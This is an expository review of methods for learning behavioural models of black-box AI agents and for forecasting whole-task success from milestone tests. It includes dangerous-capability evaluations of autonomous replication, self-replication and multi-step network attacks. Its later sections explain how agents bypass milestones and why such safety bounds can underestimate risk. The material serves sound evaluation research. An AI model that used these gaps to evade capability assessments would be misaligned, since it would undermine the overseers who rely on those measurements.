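A tester can run an agent many times and have a program work out the preconditions and effects from the results, instead of starting from an action model and checking its predictions. Most of the programs described here do this without access to the agent's code or weights. The agent only has to carry out tasks, unlike the policies of Quartey and colleagues, which also predict their own effects. Work of this kind is still uncommon. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) calls the lack of research on explicit behavioural models of agents a "notable gap".

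### From keystrokes to capabilities

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, distinguish an agent's primitive actions from its capabilities. In one of their test games, modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the actions are keystrokes, while the capabilities include defeating the monster Ganon and picking up a key. Every agent in the game can use the same keystrokes, but what it can achieve with them depends on its planning and training. An update can therefore change an agent's capabilities without changing its actions.

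Their program needs the agent, a simulator and a vocabulary. The vocabulary is a list of statements that a user would understand, such as "Ganon is alive" or "the player has the key", each with a test for whether it is true in a given game state.

To discover capabilities, the program gives the agent random tasks and records every state the agent passes through. It translates these states into the vocabulary and drops any step that changes none of the facts. Each remaining step is a candidate capability. Its add list contains the facts that became true, and its delete list contains those that became false. The program then replaces particular objects with variables and merges the candidates that match.

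A few recorded runs don't show which of the facts true beforehand were necessary. For each fact, the program therefore considers three hypotheses: the fact must be true, it must be false, or it doesn't matter. It looks for a start state and a sequence of capabilities for which two of these hypotheses predict different results. It then converts the sequence into a series of intermediate states and has the agent try to reach each one in turn. For example, to test whether "defeat Ganon" requires Ganon to be alive or dead beforehand, the program starts the agent next to a living Ganon and sets a state without Ganon as the target. If the agent gets there, Ganon did not have to be dead beforehand.

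Verma and colleagues prove that the resulting model is correct if actions have fixed results, the agent can observe the whole state, and the vocabulary can express the capabilities. They also assume "local connectivity", meaning that primitive actions can lead from any low-level state to any other state with the same description. This is plausible in the games. Some keystrokes work only when the player is facing a particular direction, which the vocabulary doesn't include, but the player can always turn around.

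In the kitchen, local connectivity would mean that the robot can always get from a half-open drawer to a fully open one. The assumption requires only that a suitable sequence of actions exists, so it can hold even if the robot's trained policy never produces that sequence. The experiments used hand-written policies and search programs as agents, so the results don't show how well the method works on trained agents.

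The experiments did show that people can plan with a model of this kind. In a study with 84 participants, one group read descriptions of the keystrokes and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities. Each participant then saw pairs of game states and chose the sequence that would take the agent from one to the other. The group that read about capabilities answered faster and more accurately.

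### Capabilities with uncertain outcomes

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended the approach to agents whose actions can have several outcomes. Its program, QACE, produces models in PPDDL, the probabilistic extension of PDDL. In one example, a café robot can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery is charged, and it is in the same place as the item. The attempt has a 70% chance of leaving the robot holding the item, a 20% chance of running out its battery and a 10% chance of changing nothing.

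Unlike the earlier program, QACE must be given the names of the agent's capabilities. It also tests the agent with policies instead of fixed sequences, because the right next step may depend on how the last one turned out. A policy might be "if the arm is empty and there is an item on the table, pick it up; if the robot is holding an item, go to the dishwasher". QACE uses a planner to find a policy for which two hypotheses predict incompatible results, then has the agent carry it out several times. After identifying which effects are possible, it estimates their probabilities from how often each one occurred.

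If the vocabulary contains every fact used in the agent's true model, QACE is guaranteed to learn all the preconditions and possible effects, and its estimated probabilities approach the true values as the number of runs grows, provided that the effects can be told apart. If some facts are missing, the learned model may be incomplete.

QACE learned each model from a single problem with at most seven objects, and the researchers tested the models on problems with more objects. They measured error by variational distance, the average difference between the probability the model assigns to an outcome and its true probability. The error was close to zero for all five agents, so operators with variables generalized to new objects. But all five agents were planning systems, which are much more likely than trained networks to behave in ways that such operators can describe.

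### Models of language-model agents

Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, applied the idea to agents controlled by neural networks. Their program, PCML (Probabilistic Capability Model Learning), describes each capability by an intent and a set of rules. The intent is what the agent should bring about, such as "the room is clean". Each rule has a condition and a list of possible outcomes with probabilities. A vacuuming robot might have this rule:

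- **Condition:** the robot has the vacuum, and it is either charged or at the charger.
- **50%:** the room is clean and the robot is no longer charged.
- **25%:** the room is clean and the robot is at the charger.
- **25%:** the robot is no longer charged, and the room is not clean.

QACE's preconditions can join facts only with "and", whereas PCML's conditions can use "and", "or" and "not" in any combination. A capability can have many rules, each for a different set of starting states.

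PCML also needs a vocabulary and a simulator, but it discovers the capabilities itself. It makes random moves in the simulator, notes which facts change, and turns each change into an intent. It then has the agent attempt the intents from various states and groups the starting states that led to the same set of outcomes. It builds two models from these groups. The pessimistic model makes predictions only for states from which the agent has already tried the capability. The optimistic model extends each group's outcomes to every state that does not belong to another group.

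The kitchen example has six true-or-false facts, so there are 64 possible states. Suppose the robot has tried to put the cup in the drawer from five of them, succeeding from three and failing from two. The pessimistic model covers only those five states. The optimistic model allows both success and failure in the 59 untested states, so in total it allows success in 62 states and failure in 61.

PCML chooses each new test by looking for a policy on which the two models disagree. Checking every possible sequence would take too long, since ten capabilities give 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps. The program instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs:

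1. Starting from the current state, follow a branch of capabilities that has scored well or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Extend the branch, and simulate the results in both models.
3. Score the branch by how much the two predictions differ, and use the score to update the earlier choices on that branch.
4. After 1,000 rounds, choose the best-scoring capability for each state. These choices form the policy for the test.

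The agent carries out this policy 25 times. PCML adds the results to its data, rebuilds both models and usually starts the next test from a state where the last one ended. It stops when 20 tests in a row reveal nothing new, or when time runs out. One version of the search computes the full range of outcomes under each model. Another version follows individual sampled states and is usually more accurate.

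This procedure avoids one weakness of testing skills from prepared starts, because the agent reaches most of the test states through its own earlier actions. If the agent tends to leave drawers half open, the data will include half-open drawers. The model can distinguish them from fully open drawers only if the vocabulary can express the difference.

### What PCML guarantees

Bramblett and colleagues define soundness and completeness relative to the recorded attempts. A model is complete if it allows every outcome in the record, and sound if it allows no others. The pessimistic model is both, and the optimistic model is complete. Bramblett and colleagues also state in one theorem that the optimistic model is sound, but their proof establishes only completeness. These properties are little evidence of how well a model predicts new situations, since a plain list of the recorded attempts would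 also have both. They point out that soundness relative to partial data "does not hold for any model that generalizes".

The method also provably converges. If the vocabulary can express the agent's true behaviour, and the data include every possible outcome of every skill in every state, the two models agree and are correct. With unlimited repetitions, their probabilities become exact too. The kitchen has at most 192 combinations of state and skill, so a tester could try them all, but with thirty facts there would be more than a billion states in which to test each skill.

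### What the models revealed

One of the test agents used GPT-4.1-mini to move around a seven-by-seven grid with lava, a key and two locked doors. Another, based on a robot system called SayCan, used the small language model Llama-3.1-8B to choose skills for a simulated arm that stacks blocks. A third, the vision-language model Phi-4, moved blocks after seeing a picture of them. The researchers also tested several conventional planning agents and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a cooking game.

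| Agent | Intent | What the model showed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini in the grid | Go to the north-west quadrant | Succeeds 10% of the time; picks up a key and opens a door unnecessarily |
| GPT-4.1-mini in the grid | Get the blue key, which is in the south-west | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when it starts near the key |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the arm | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time; picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |
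| Planning agent | Put down block A | Always puts it on C if C is clear, otherwise on B |

A tester would probably not have guessed that starting near the key makes the agent fail. In the last row, the planning agent may be able to put A on B while C is clear but never choose to. Preferences are hard to tell from inabilities in a model learned from behaviour, and Bramblett and colleagues list this as an open problem.

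PCML's tests were more informative than random sequences of capabilities. With the same learning method, PCML's tests gave an error (variational distance) about 60% lower than random sequences did in the grid and the cooking game, and about 20% lower for the arm, whose behaviour was very erratic. In a simple block-stacking world, random testing needed 19 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. These figures compare two ways of choosing tests, so they don't show that the models are accurate enough to plan with.

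### Accuracy on one step at a time

To measure the error, the researchers had each agent carry out 1,000 random sequences of 10 to 30 capabilities. They compared how often the agent and the model went from each starting state to each resulting state. They scored each step separately and did not test whether the model could predict the success of a whole sequence. They also removed rules under which the capability failed to achieve its intent, so the scores are less informative about how well the models predict failure.

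As with the half-open drawer, a model with the right average for every step can still give wrong forecasts for sequences, even if its data come from sequences. In the grid, the vocabulary records only which quadrant the agent is in. Suppose the agent gets the key 95% of the time from one side of the north-west quadrant and 65% from the other, and the test sequences put it on each side equally often. A model with an 80% success rate for the whole quadrant would have no measured error. But if one capability always leaves the agent on the worse side, fetching the key right after using it will succeed 65% of the time, not 80%. To detect this, a tester would have to score the plan as a whole, or check whether the error on a step depends on what the agent did before it.

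### A model that fits and a model that is small

PCML's rules can describe any behaviour that depends only on the facts in the vocabulary, because each state can have its own rule if necessary. So the fact that such a model exists is not evidence that an agent's skills combine in a simple way.

PCML's final output is the pessimistic model, which covers only states observed during learning. When many conditions share a pattern, the program can store them compactly, but it doesn't extend the pattern to new states. A planner can use the model to combine known steps into a new sequence, but only if the agent has already tried each capability in the state where the plan uses it.

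Bramblett and colleagues also tried replacing individual objects and places with variables, as in a STRIPS operator. These more general models scored poorly. The GPT-4.1-mini agent, for example, could pick up the key from some quadrants but not from others with the same connections to the rest of the grid. A single operator for "pick up the key from any connected quadrant" was therefore wrong.

Operators with variables worked for QACE's planning systems but not for these agents, which suggests that the agents behave less regularly. The vocabulary may be partly responsible, because two quadrants with the same connections can differ in where the lava lies. A better set of facts might have made the behaviour look regular. GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are also weak by the standards of late 2026, and a model of a stronger agent that almost always succeeds would need far fewer exceptions.

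Complicated conditions also take more data to learn. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) proves that any method guaranteed to learn a safe model, meaning one whose plans also work in reality, needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of facts in a condition. With 50 facts, each of which can be required to be true or false, there are 100 possible conditions that involve one fact, 156,800 that join three with "and", and about 68 million that join five. A short action model is therefore easier to learn and to use, but only if the agent's behaviour really is that simple.

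### Inventing the vocabulary

The methods described so far use a vocabulary that somebody has supplied. SkillWrapper, a system by Yang and colleagues that treats robot skills as black boxes, invents its own predicates, such as "the cup is in the hand". It starts with none and adds them when its current model cannot explain the data.

Suppose the kitchen robot has put the cup in the drawer once and failed once. If every known precondition held both times, the vocabulary must be missing a predicate. SkillWrapper prompts GPT-5, a vision-language model, with images from both attempts to propose a predicate that separates them, such as "the drawer is wide open". It keeps the predicate only if operators that use it explain the recorded successes and failures well enough. It also looks for a new predicate when a success and a failure appear to have had the same effects. This procedure automates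 splitting the symbol "open" into "half open" and "fully open".

To collect data, GPT-5 proposes sequences of skills. SkillWrapper favours sequences that contain rarely tested pairs of skills and should produce a mix of successes and failures. It then groups the results by their effects and turns each group into an operator, whose preconditions are the facts that held at the start of every attempt in the group.

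SkillWrapper, unlike PCML, was tested on whole plans. In a simulated kitchen, a robot could pick up, place, cut, cook and stack burger ingredients. SkillWrapper learned from five sequences of 15 skills each. It then had to solve 20 easy problems of up to 7 steps and 20 hard ones of up to 15, and to recognise that 10 others were impossible. A problem counted as solved if any of up to ten plans worked.

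| Source of the action model | Easy problems | Hard problems | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper, sequences chosen without scoring | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| Learned with the simulator's own predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |

A vision-language model that chose each action without an action model solved 46% of the easy problems and 14% of the hard ones. Learning explicit operators therefore helped a great deal with new sequences.

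Extra attempts added little to these scores. Counting each unsolved problem as ten failed plans, SkillWrapper averaged 2.7 failed plans on easy problems and 6.3 on hard ones. Unsolved problems account for 2.6 of the 2.7 and 6.0 of the 6.3, so SkillWrapper usually solved a problem with its first plan or not at all.

The predicates SkillWrapper invented gave better results on hard and impossible problems than the simulator's own predicates, even though the simulator's describe every state exactly. Predicates that fully describe a kitchen may not allow short preconditions, although more data might also have removed the difference.

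The researchers trained SkillWrapper on a real robot arm in three small settings, each with only some of the objects, and then tested it with all the objects together. The test setting had 34 possible states, compared with fewer than ten in each training setting. Over three runs of five new problems, SkillWrapper succeeded nine times (60%) and the expert's operators eight times (53%). The learned operators therefore carried over to a larger setting, but the difference is too small to conclude that they were better than the expert's.

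Yang and colleagues assume, however, that every skill has a fixed result and changes only the objects named in its instruction. Commands in a simulated grid can easily satisfy both conditions, but a robot's skill for opening a drawer breaks the second if it also jolts the table. The tests show that SkillWrapper can find a compact model of skills that behave roughly like operators, but not how often trained policies behave that way.

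The formal guarantees are also weaker than they sound. The soundness theorem shows that at least one recorded attempt supports each operator, which does not ensure that the operator works every time its preconditions hold. The completeness theorem limits the share of possible results that the model misses. With n independent samples, the chance that this share exceeds ε is at most

|H| × e^(−nε)

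where |H| is the number of models the system could have learned. Suppose there are 20 facts, and a precondition can require each one to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. That gives 3²⁰ possible preconditions for a single operator. To be 95% sure of missing less than 5% of the possible results, the system would need about 500 independent samples. In the simulated kitchen it had 75, which it had chosen deliberately rather than independently.

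### When the agent changes

A learned model describes the agent as it was during the tests. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that can collect rock samples with a half-charged battery, but needs a full battery after an update. Mission planners who still use the old model will make plans that the rover cannot carry out.

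New abilities are easier to notice than lost ones. If the rover does something that the old model rules out, one recording is enough to reveal the change. But if it can no longer collect samples on half a battery, it may recharge first, so the recording will contain no failed attempt.

The program DAAISy looks for lost abilities by comparing plan lengths. If the old model has a three-step plan for getting from one state to another, but the updated agent takes five steps, one of the three steps may no longer work. DAAISy finds the point where the two plans diverge and marks the old model's action there for testing. It then tests only the marked preconditions and effects, and keeps the rest of the old model. The comparison works only if the agent always takes the shortest route, and many trained agents don't.

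The researchers tested DAAISy on six standard planning problems. They changed some or all of a model's entries and gave DAAISy a recording of ten actions. When half of the entries had changed, DAAISy needed far fewer tests than a program that relearned the model from scratch to the same accuracy.

| Planning problem | Entries in the model | Tests to relearn from scratch | Tests with DAAISy |
|---|---|---|---|
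| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

Because DAAISy doesn't retest everything, it can miss changes that the ten recorded actions don't reveal. When more than half of the entries had changed, its model was still at least 70% accurate in five of the six problems, but only a complete retest always produced a fully accurate model.

In these experiments, every change affected only particular entries in an action model, so the other entries were still correct. An update to a neural agent may not be limited in this way. Even a redundant skill file can make an agent worse at familiar problems, as in the SkillFusion experiments. If an update can slightly change every success rate, no old entry is safe to keep, and a tester may have to sample all the capabilities again.

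### Recovering a hidden action model

Some programs learn an entire action model, including its predicates, from lists of actions alone. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) presents one such program, SIFT. If a delivery robot picks up a parcel, moves, drops the parcel and picks it up again, SIFT gets only the names of these actions and the objects involved. It then tests possible predicates one at a time.

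Suppose there is a fact about the parcel that only picking up and dropping can change. The recording alternates between the two, so one could make the fact true and the other make it false. This candidate fits the data and may correspond to "the robot is holding the parcel". Now suppose there is a fact that only picking up can change. The robot picked up the parcel twice, so the second pick-up would have to make the fact true when it was already true. SIFT assumes that every effect changes something, so it rejects this candidate.

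SIFT learned models that passed every test in all 14 standard planning problems, including tests on larger versions, when the recordings listed the actions and also showed when two recordings passed through the same state. When the recordings listed only the actions, it passed every test in 12 of the problems. It failed almost completely on the other two, Grid and Sokoban, because random actions soon lead to dead ends there and the recordings contain too little information.

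These results depend on the assumption that a hidden STRIPS model produced the recordings. SIFT therefore shows that a compact model can be recovered from little data if one exists, but not that a trained agent has one. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) notes that SYNTH, a successor that also uses information about states, still assumes that effects always change something. In *Representation learning to act and plan*, Bonet and Geffner (2026) report that DIAS, a neural system given recorded states and the names of the actions, learned 12 of 13 planning problems accurately in most of its runs. It never succeeded on the remaining one, Satellite, which breaks such assumptions because some actions have effects that change nothing and different actions can explain the same change.

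Bonet and Geffner also describe an experiment by Muñoz-Molina, Gomez and Geffner, who trained transformers to classify action sequences as possible or impossible. The sequences were generated from a hidden STRIPS model, which the networks had to learn implicitly. To read out what a network had learned, the researchers added artificial actions that change nothing and have a single fact as their precondition. If the network classifies such an action as possible after a sequence, it is treating that fact as true. The researchers could use these classifications to write out an ordinary STRIPS model and give it to a planner.

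All three versions of the transformer were more than 99% accurate on their training data for a block-stacking problem. On the test sequences, a version with a modified attention mechanism scored 99.8%, while two with standard designs scored 24% and 36%. A compact action model had generated the data and would have predicted every sequence correctly, but the two standard networks fitted the training examples almost perfectly without learning that model.

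## Predicting whole-task success from tests of its milestones

A good action model would forecast the result of any sequence of an agent's skills. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually want a forecast for only one sequence, the steps of a long, harmful task such as acquiring money and computers without human help. Even a small chance of success may be unacceptable, and small chances are hard to measure by running the whole task.

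Suppose the task has four stages and the agent passes each one 10% of the time. It then completes the task about once in 10,000 runs. Nine runs in ten end at the first stage, so they provide no information about the other three. If the evaluators instead run each stage 100 times, they can expect about ten successes per stage. Multiplying the four rates gives an estimate with a typical error of about 64% of the true value, compared with 100% for an estimate from 10,000 full runs.

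Tests of parts can also support the conclusion that an agent *lacks* a capability. If every component of a task is necessary, an agent that fails at one of them can't do the whole task. RepliBench, a set of evaluations from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests the components of autonomous replication rather than the whole process. But tests of parts and tests of wholes can give conflicting evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats a study with more integrated scenarios as weak evidence that models were approaching autonomous replication, and the RepliBench study as weak evidence that they were not. Neither study covered the full chain of obstacles.

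### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a procedure for such estimates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They split a task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, they prepare a starting state in which a person has already done the earlier work, run the agent from there several times, and record how often it passes. The estimate for a task with n milestones is

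P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Because a person prepared the starting states, the method is in practice a version of the product rule, though it looks like the chain rule of probability.

If the agent never passes a milestone, multiplying the milestones' success rates gives an estimate of zero, which is too confident after only a few runs. Phuong and colleagues therefore first treat every possible success rate as equally likely, then update on the results. After ten failures in ten runs, the average estimate of a milestone's success rate is one in twelve. On the "Implement paper" task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at all four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues note in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) that the resulting upper bound on success in one full attempt was below one in 2,700.

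Phuong and colleagues also had a way to use human help on milestones that the agent never passes. At each step the model proposes several actions, and an expert picks the most probable one that would make progress. Picking the i-th most probable proposal multiplies the estimated probability of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even picking the first one halves it. Ten trivial steps would lower the estimate by a factor of about a thousand, even if the model's first proposal were right every time. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that these expert-based estimates had little relation to actual success rates.

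### Ten tasks graded in two ways

Højmark and colleagues also tested the milestone method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for their success rates to be measured directly. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and involved using a terminal, running Python code and solving logic or mathematics problems. The researchers chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which should favour the method. The agents, based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, attempted each whole task and each milestone 100 times. Where an agent had successful runs, later milestones started from the states those runs left rather than from a human solution.

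Under the strict grading rule, a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The measured success rate under this rule fell outside the forecast's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks.

That task required the agent to modify a short program, run it and modify it again. The milestone estimate was 0.1%, while the full runs succeeded 1% of the time. Only seven of the 100 attempts at the first milestone had passed, all with poor solutions, and every test of the second milestone started from one of these seven. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate about fortyfold, to 4.3%. The measured 1% is one success in 100 runs, so it doesn't show which estimate was closer.

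The other grading rule counted only the final answer. Under this rule, seven of the ten measured rates fell outside the interval. On a task about volumes of refrigerant, the method predicted a 56% success rate, and the agent succeeded 91% of the time. On a search through folders of puzzles, it predicted 39%, and the measured rate was 79%. Two of the seven rates were outside the interval by less than two percentage points, which could be chance with 100 runs, but the estimate was below the measured rate on all ten tasks.

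The cause is that agents find routes that the milestones exclude. An agent can solve a crossword in almost any order, and can often fix the bugs in a large program in more than one order. It may also guess an intermediate result, or never need it. In one of the ten tasks, the milestone required a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a dangerous-capability test with eight fixed milestones. In one setting, agents reached a later milestone in 94% of runs but an earlier one in only 79%, because they could bypass the earlier one.

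### Nineteen newer agents on chains of twenty

A test from August 2026 also found an underestimate in models newer than GPT-4o. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repair jobs on simulated web services. In one job, a nightly download fails because a login token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token and report the latest reading. The researchers built each chain one subtask at a time, writing each new subtask to start from the state left by a successful run of the previous ones. This let them test each subtask both alone and as part of a chain.

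Subtasks tested alone succeeded 92.9% of the time. For chains of two, multiplying the separate success rates gave about 84%, about the same as the measured rate. For chains of twenty, the product was 41.4%, but agents succeeded 74.4% of the time. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, which implies about 35% for twenty in a row, but it completed 72.7%.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations but do not separate their effects. One is that the grading passes a chain if the last subtask is right, along with any earlier steps that later ones depend on, so an agent can leave some of the other work undone. Successful runs of twenty subtasks made a median of only 14 calls to the agent's tools. As with the milestones, the product estimates the chance of success at all twenty subtasks, which the chain doesn't require.

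The other explanation is that an agent that handles the early subtasks in a given simulated world tends to handle the later ones too. Failures were concentrated in two of the nine worlds behind the 74.4% figure, where agents completed 4% and 18% of the twenty-subtask chains. In the other seven, the published counts imply a rate of about 92%. Nearly all the failures in those two worlds came at the end, when the agent had put the services into the right state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer.

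The comparison somewhat favours the agents because it leaves out two worlds in which no model ever completed the full chain. With them included, success on twenty subtasks averages 60.9%, still well above the forecast of 41.4%, though that forecast covers only the other nine worlds. On CompWoB+, by contrast, two small models did far worse than the product rule predicted. The agents, tasks and grading all differ between the two benchmarks, so it isn't clear which accounts for the opposite results.

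### What a failed attempt erases

A forecast for one attempt may be of little use for predicting success in deployment, where an agent can try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study what evaluators can conclude about many attempts when every test has failed, as in "Implement paper". Their answer depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. In one version of the model, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, while in another, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. Suppose there are four milestones with ten failed tests each, and the evaluators want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. They can claim this for up to 185 attempts if failure erases all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

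An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone has a 0.912⁴⁰, or 2.5%, chance of failing all forty tests. After forty failures, the evaluators therefore cannot rule out such an agent at 97.5% confidence.

If failure erases all progress, this agent needs four successes in a row. The chance that any particular four attempts all succeed is 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a run could start, so

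P(task within B attempts) ≤ (B − 3) × 0.00006

The formula puts the risk below 1% for up to 169 attempts. It slightly overstates the risk, and an exact calculation raises the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can come at any time. The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, which is already too high for a 1% limit. In 185 attempts the agent would average 16 successes and complete the task more than 99.9% of the time. With the same forty failures in testing, the chance of completing the task can therefore be about 1% or nearly 100%, depending on how many attempts the agent gets.

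Closing this gap through more testing can take millions of tests. To show that a four-milestone task has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completion within a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 tests with no successes if failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if progress is kept. Many real tasks lie in between. An agent that has opened an account still has it when the next step fails, but a crash may destroy an hour of unsaved work. The model covers such cases with checkpoints, and a failure sends the agent back to the last one it passed.

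### From prepared states to deployment

These limits hold only if the agent must pass the milestones in order, with no shortcuts. They also require what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that success rates from the prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The tests can't confirm this assumption, which fails, for example, if the agent improves with practice or works better from its own half-finished program than from one that a person wrote for the test.

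The assumption also fails when one hidden cause affects several steps. Suppose the agent can use a programming tool in half of all deployments, and both steps of a task depend on that tool. In separate tests, each step succeeds half the time, so the product rule predicts that both will succeed a quarter of the time. But in each deployment, either both steps succeed or neither does, so the agent completes the task half the time.

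Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin toss to make the same point, and add the opposite case. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but they never succeed together. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

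The coin examples correspond to correlations of 1 and −1. The range of possible success rates for the whole task widens with more steps. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, multiplying their success rates gives 60%, but the actual rate at which all ten succeed together can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how their failures overlap.

A shared cause matters most for rare capabilities. If each of four steps works 1% of the time, multiplying the rates gives a one in 100 million chance of completing the task. But if all four work exactly when the same hidden condition holds, the true chance is one in 100, so the estimate is too low by a factor of a million even though each measurement was accurate.

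Few studies have measured how strongly success on one step correlates with success on others. Lin and colleagues tested two models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which a program can judge every step. Steps tended to succeed together, and for both models the product of the steps' success rates underestimated whole-task success at every length beyond a few steps. On chains of ordinary questions, they found a correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was barely distinguishable from zero.

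### Which way the forecast errs

Forecasts from parts can be wrong in either direction, depending on what happens in the full run.

| What happens in the full run | Forecast from separate tests |
|---|---|
| A step leaves a worse starting state than the one the tester prepared | Too high |
| The long record of earlier work makes the agent less accurate | Too high |
| The agent skips milestones, reorders them or finds another route | Too low |
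| The agent retries failed steps | Too low |
| Steps tend to succeed or fail together | Too low |

A hand-off failure, such as a robot arm stopping short because an earlier skill left a drawer open, belongs in the first row. Such failures do not invalidate a safety bound, because if the agent does worse from its own states than from the prepared ones, the transport assumption holds and the true risk is lower than the evaluators calculated. A company that wants to rely on the agent has the opposite concern, since its customers will suffer from the failures that the separate tests missed.

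For dangerous capabilities, the last three rows are the ones to worry about, and two of them probably matter more as agents improve. A more capable agent can find more routes that the evaluators did not think of, and is more likely to notice a failed step and try again. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents still often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

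Several of these effects can occur in the same run and partly cancel, so an accurate forecast on one task is weak evidence that the method is sound. The milestone estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were mostly accurate when the strict grading rule removed the alternative routes. But real users and attackers don't enforce the milestones, so those routes remain open in practice.

### What finite tests can certify

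Even with perfect measurements, no practical number of tests can verify some claims about an agent. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) distinguishes claims about average performance from claims that an agent follows a rule in every case.

Tests can certify averages, even for several environments at once. If the environments contain the same situations in different proportions, the tester can draw one sample from a mixture of them and reweight the results for each environment. For m environments, an accuracy of ε and a permitted chance of error δ, the number of tests needed is on the order of

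(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here V measures how far the environments differ from the best common mixture. When the environments overlap heavily, V is small and adding more of them requires few extra samples. The tester has to sample each environment separately if they have nothing in common.

Reweighting can also correct the product rule, as it did for the half-open drawer in the kitchen example. But the tester has to know that the width of the gap matters and how often each width occurs, which requires watching the agent open the drawer.

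A STRIPS operator is the other kind of claim, that an action succeeds in *every* state that meets its preconditions. Suppose a kitchen has thirty true-or-false facts, and therefore about a billion possible states. One robot never fails, while another fails in 201 of these states, which could be anywhere. A million tests, however they are chosen, have at most about a 19% chance of hitting one of the 201. If they all miss, both robots have perfect records, so the tester must give both the same estimate of the number of failing states, and that estimate can't be within 100 of the truth for both.

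Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. It applies even if the agent is a fairly simple program and the number of tests exceeds the program's length. Tests of the agent's behaviour alone cannot solve the problem, though looking inside the agent might help.

The result doesn't apply when the tester knows something about the structure of the agent's errors. Parity functions, for example, check whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests will almost certainly expose a wrong one. Knowing that an agent's behaviour came from a short hidden action model would help in a similar way, and programs that recover such models from recordings assume this. But a finite record of successes can't show that the assumption is true, because an agent with a few hidden exceptions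 could have produced the same record.

### Better tests and clearer claims

The most direct remedy is to run whole tasks wherever agents succeed often enough, or at least get far enough, for the results to be informative. UK AISI did this with two simulated computer networks, which required attacks of 32 and 7 steps. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the best models' average progress on the longer attack rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 with the same amount of computation, and the best single run completed 22. Counting steps makes failed runs informative, and every step starts from a state that the agent produced itself. Allowing ten times as much computation improved performance by up to 59%, so a forecast from tests with limited computation may be too low for an attacker who can use more.

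When whole-task success is too rare to measure, evaluators can save the states in which the agent passes each milestone and start tests of the next milestone from a random sample of those states. The measured success rates are then much closer to the conditional rates that the chain rule requires. Engineers use a similar method, subset simulation, to estimate rare structural failures, and Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing more from that field. The sample must contain enough different states, and the program-editing task had too few, with only seven. Sampling the agent's own states also does not account for routes that bypass the milestones.

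Evaluators can check for such routes by applying the same milestones to easier tasks of the same kind and comparing the forecast with full runs graded only on the final result. If agents regularly beat the forecast on those tasks, the estimate for the harder task is probably also too low. Recording which steps succeed together in each run would show whether the product of their success rates leaves out a shared cause.

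Wu and colleagues advise evaluators to state the assumptions behind any guarantee. From the record of forty failures, an evaluator could claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within ten attempts, assuming that it keeps its progress after a failure, has no route around the four milestones, and never does better in deployment than from the prepared states.
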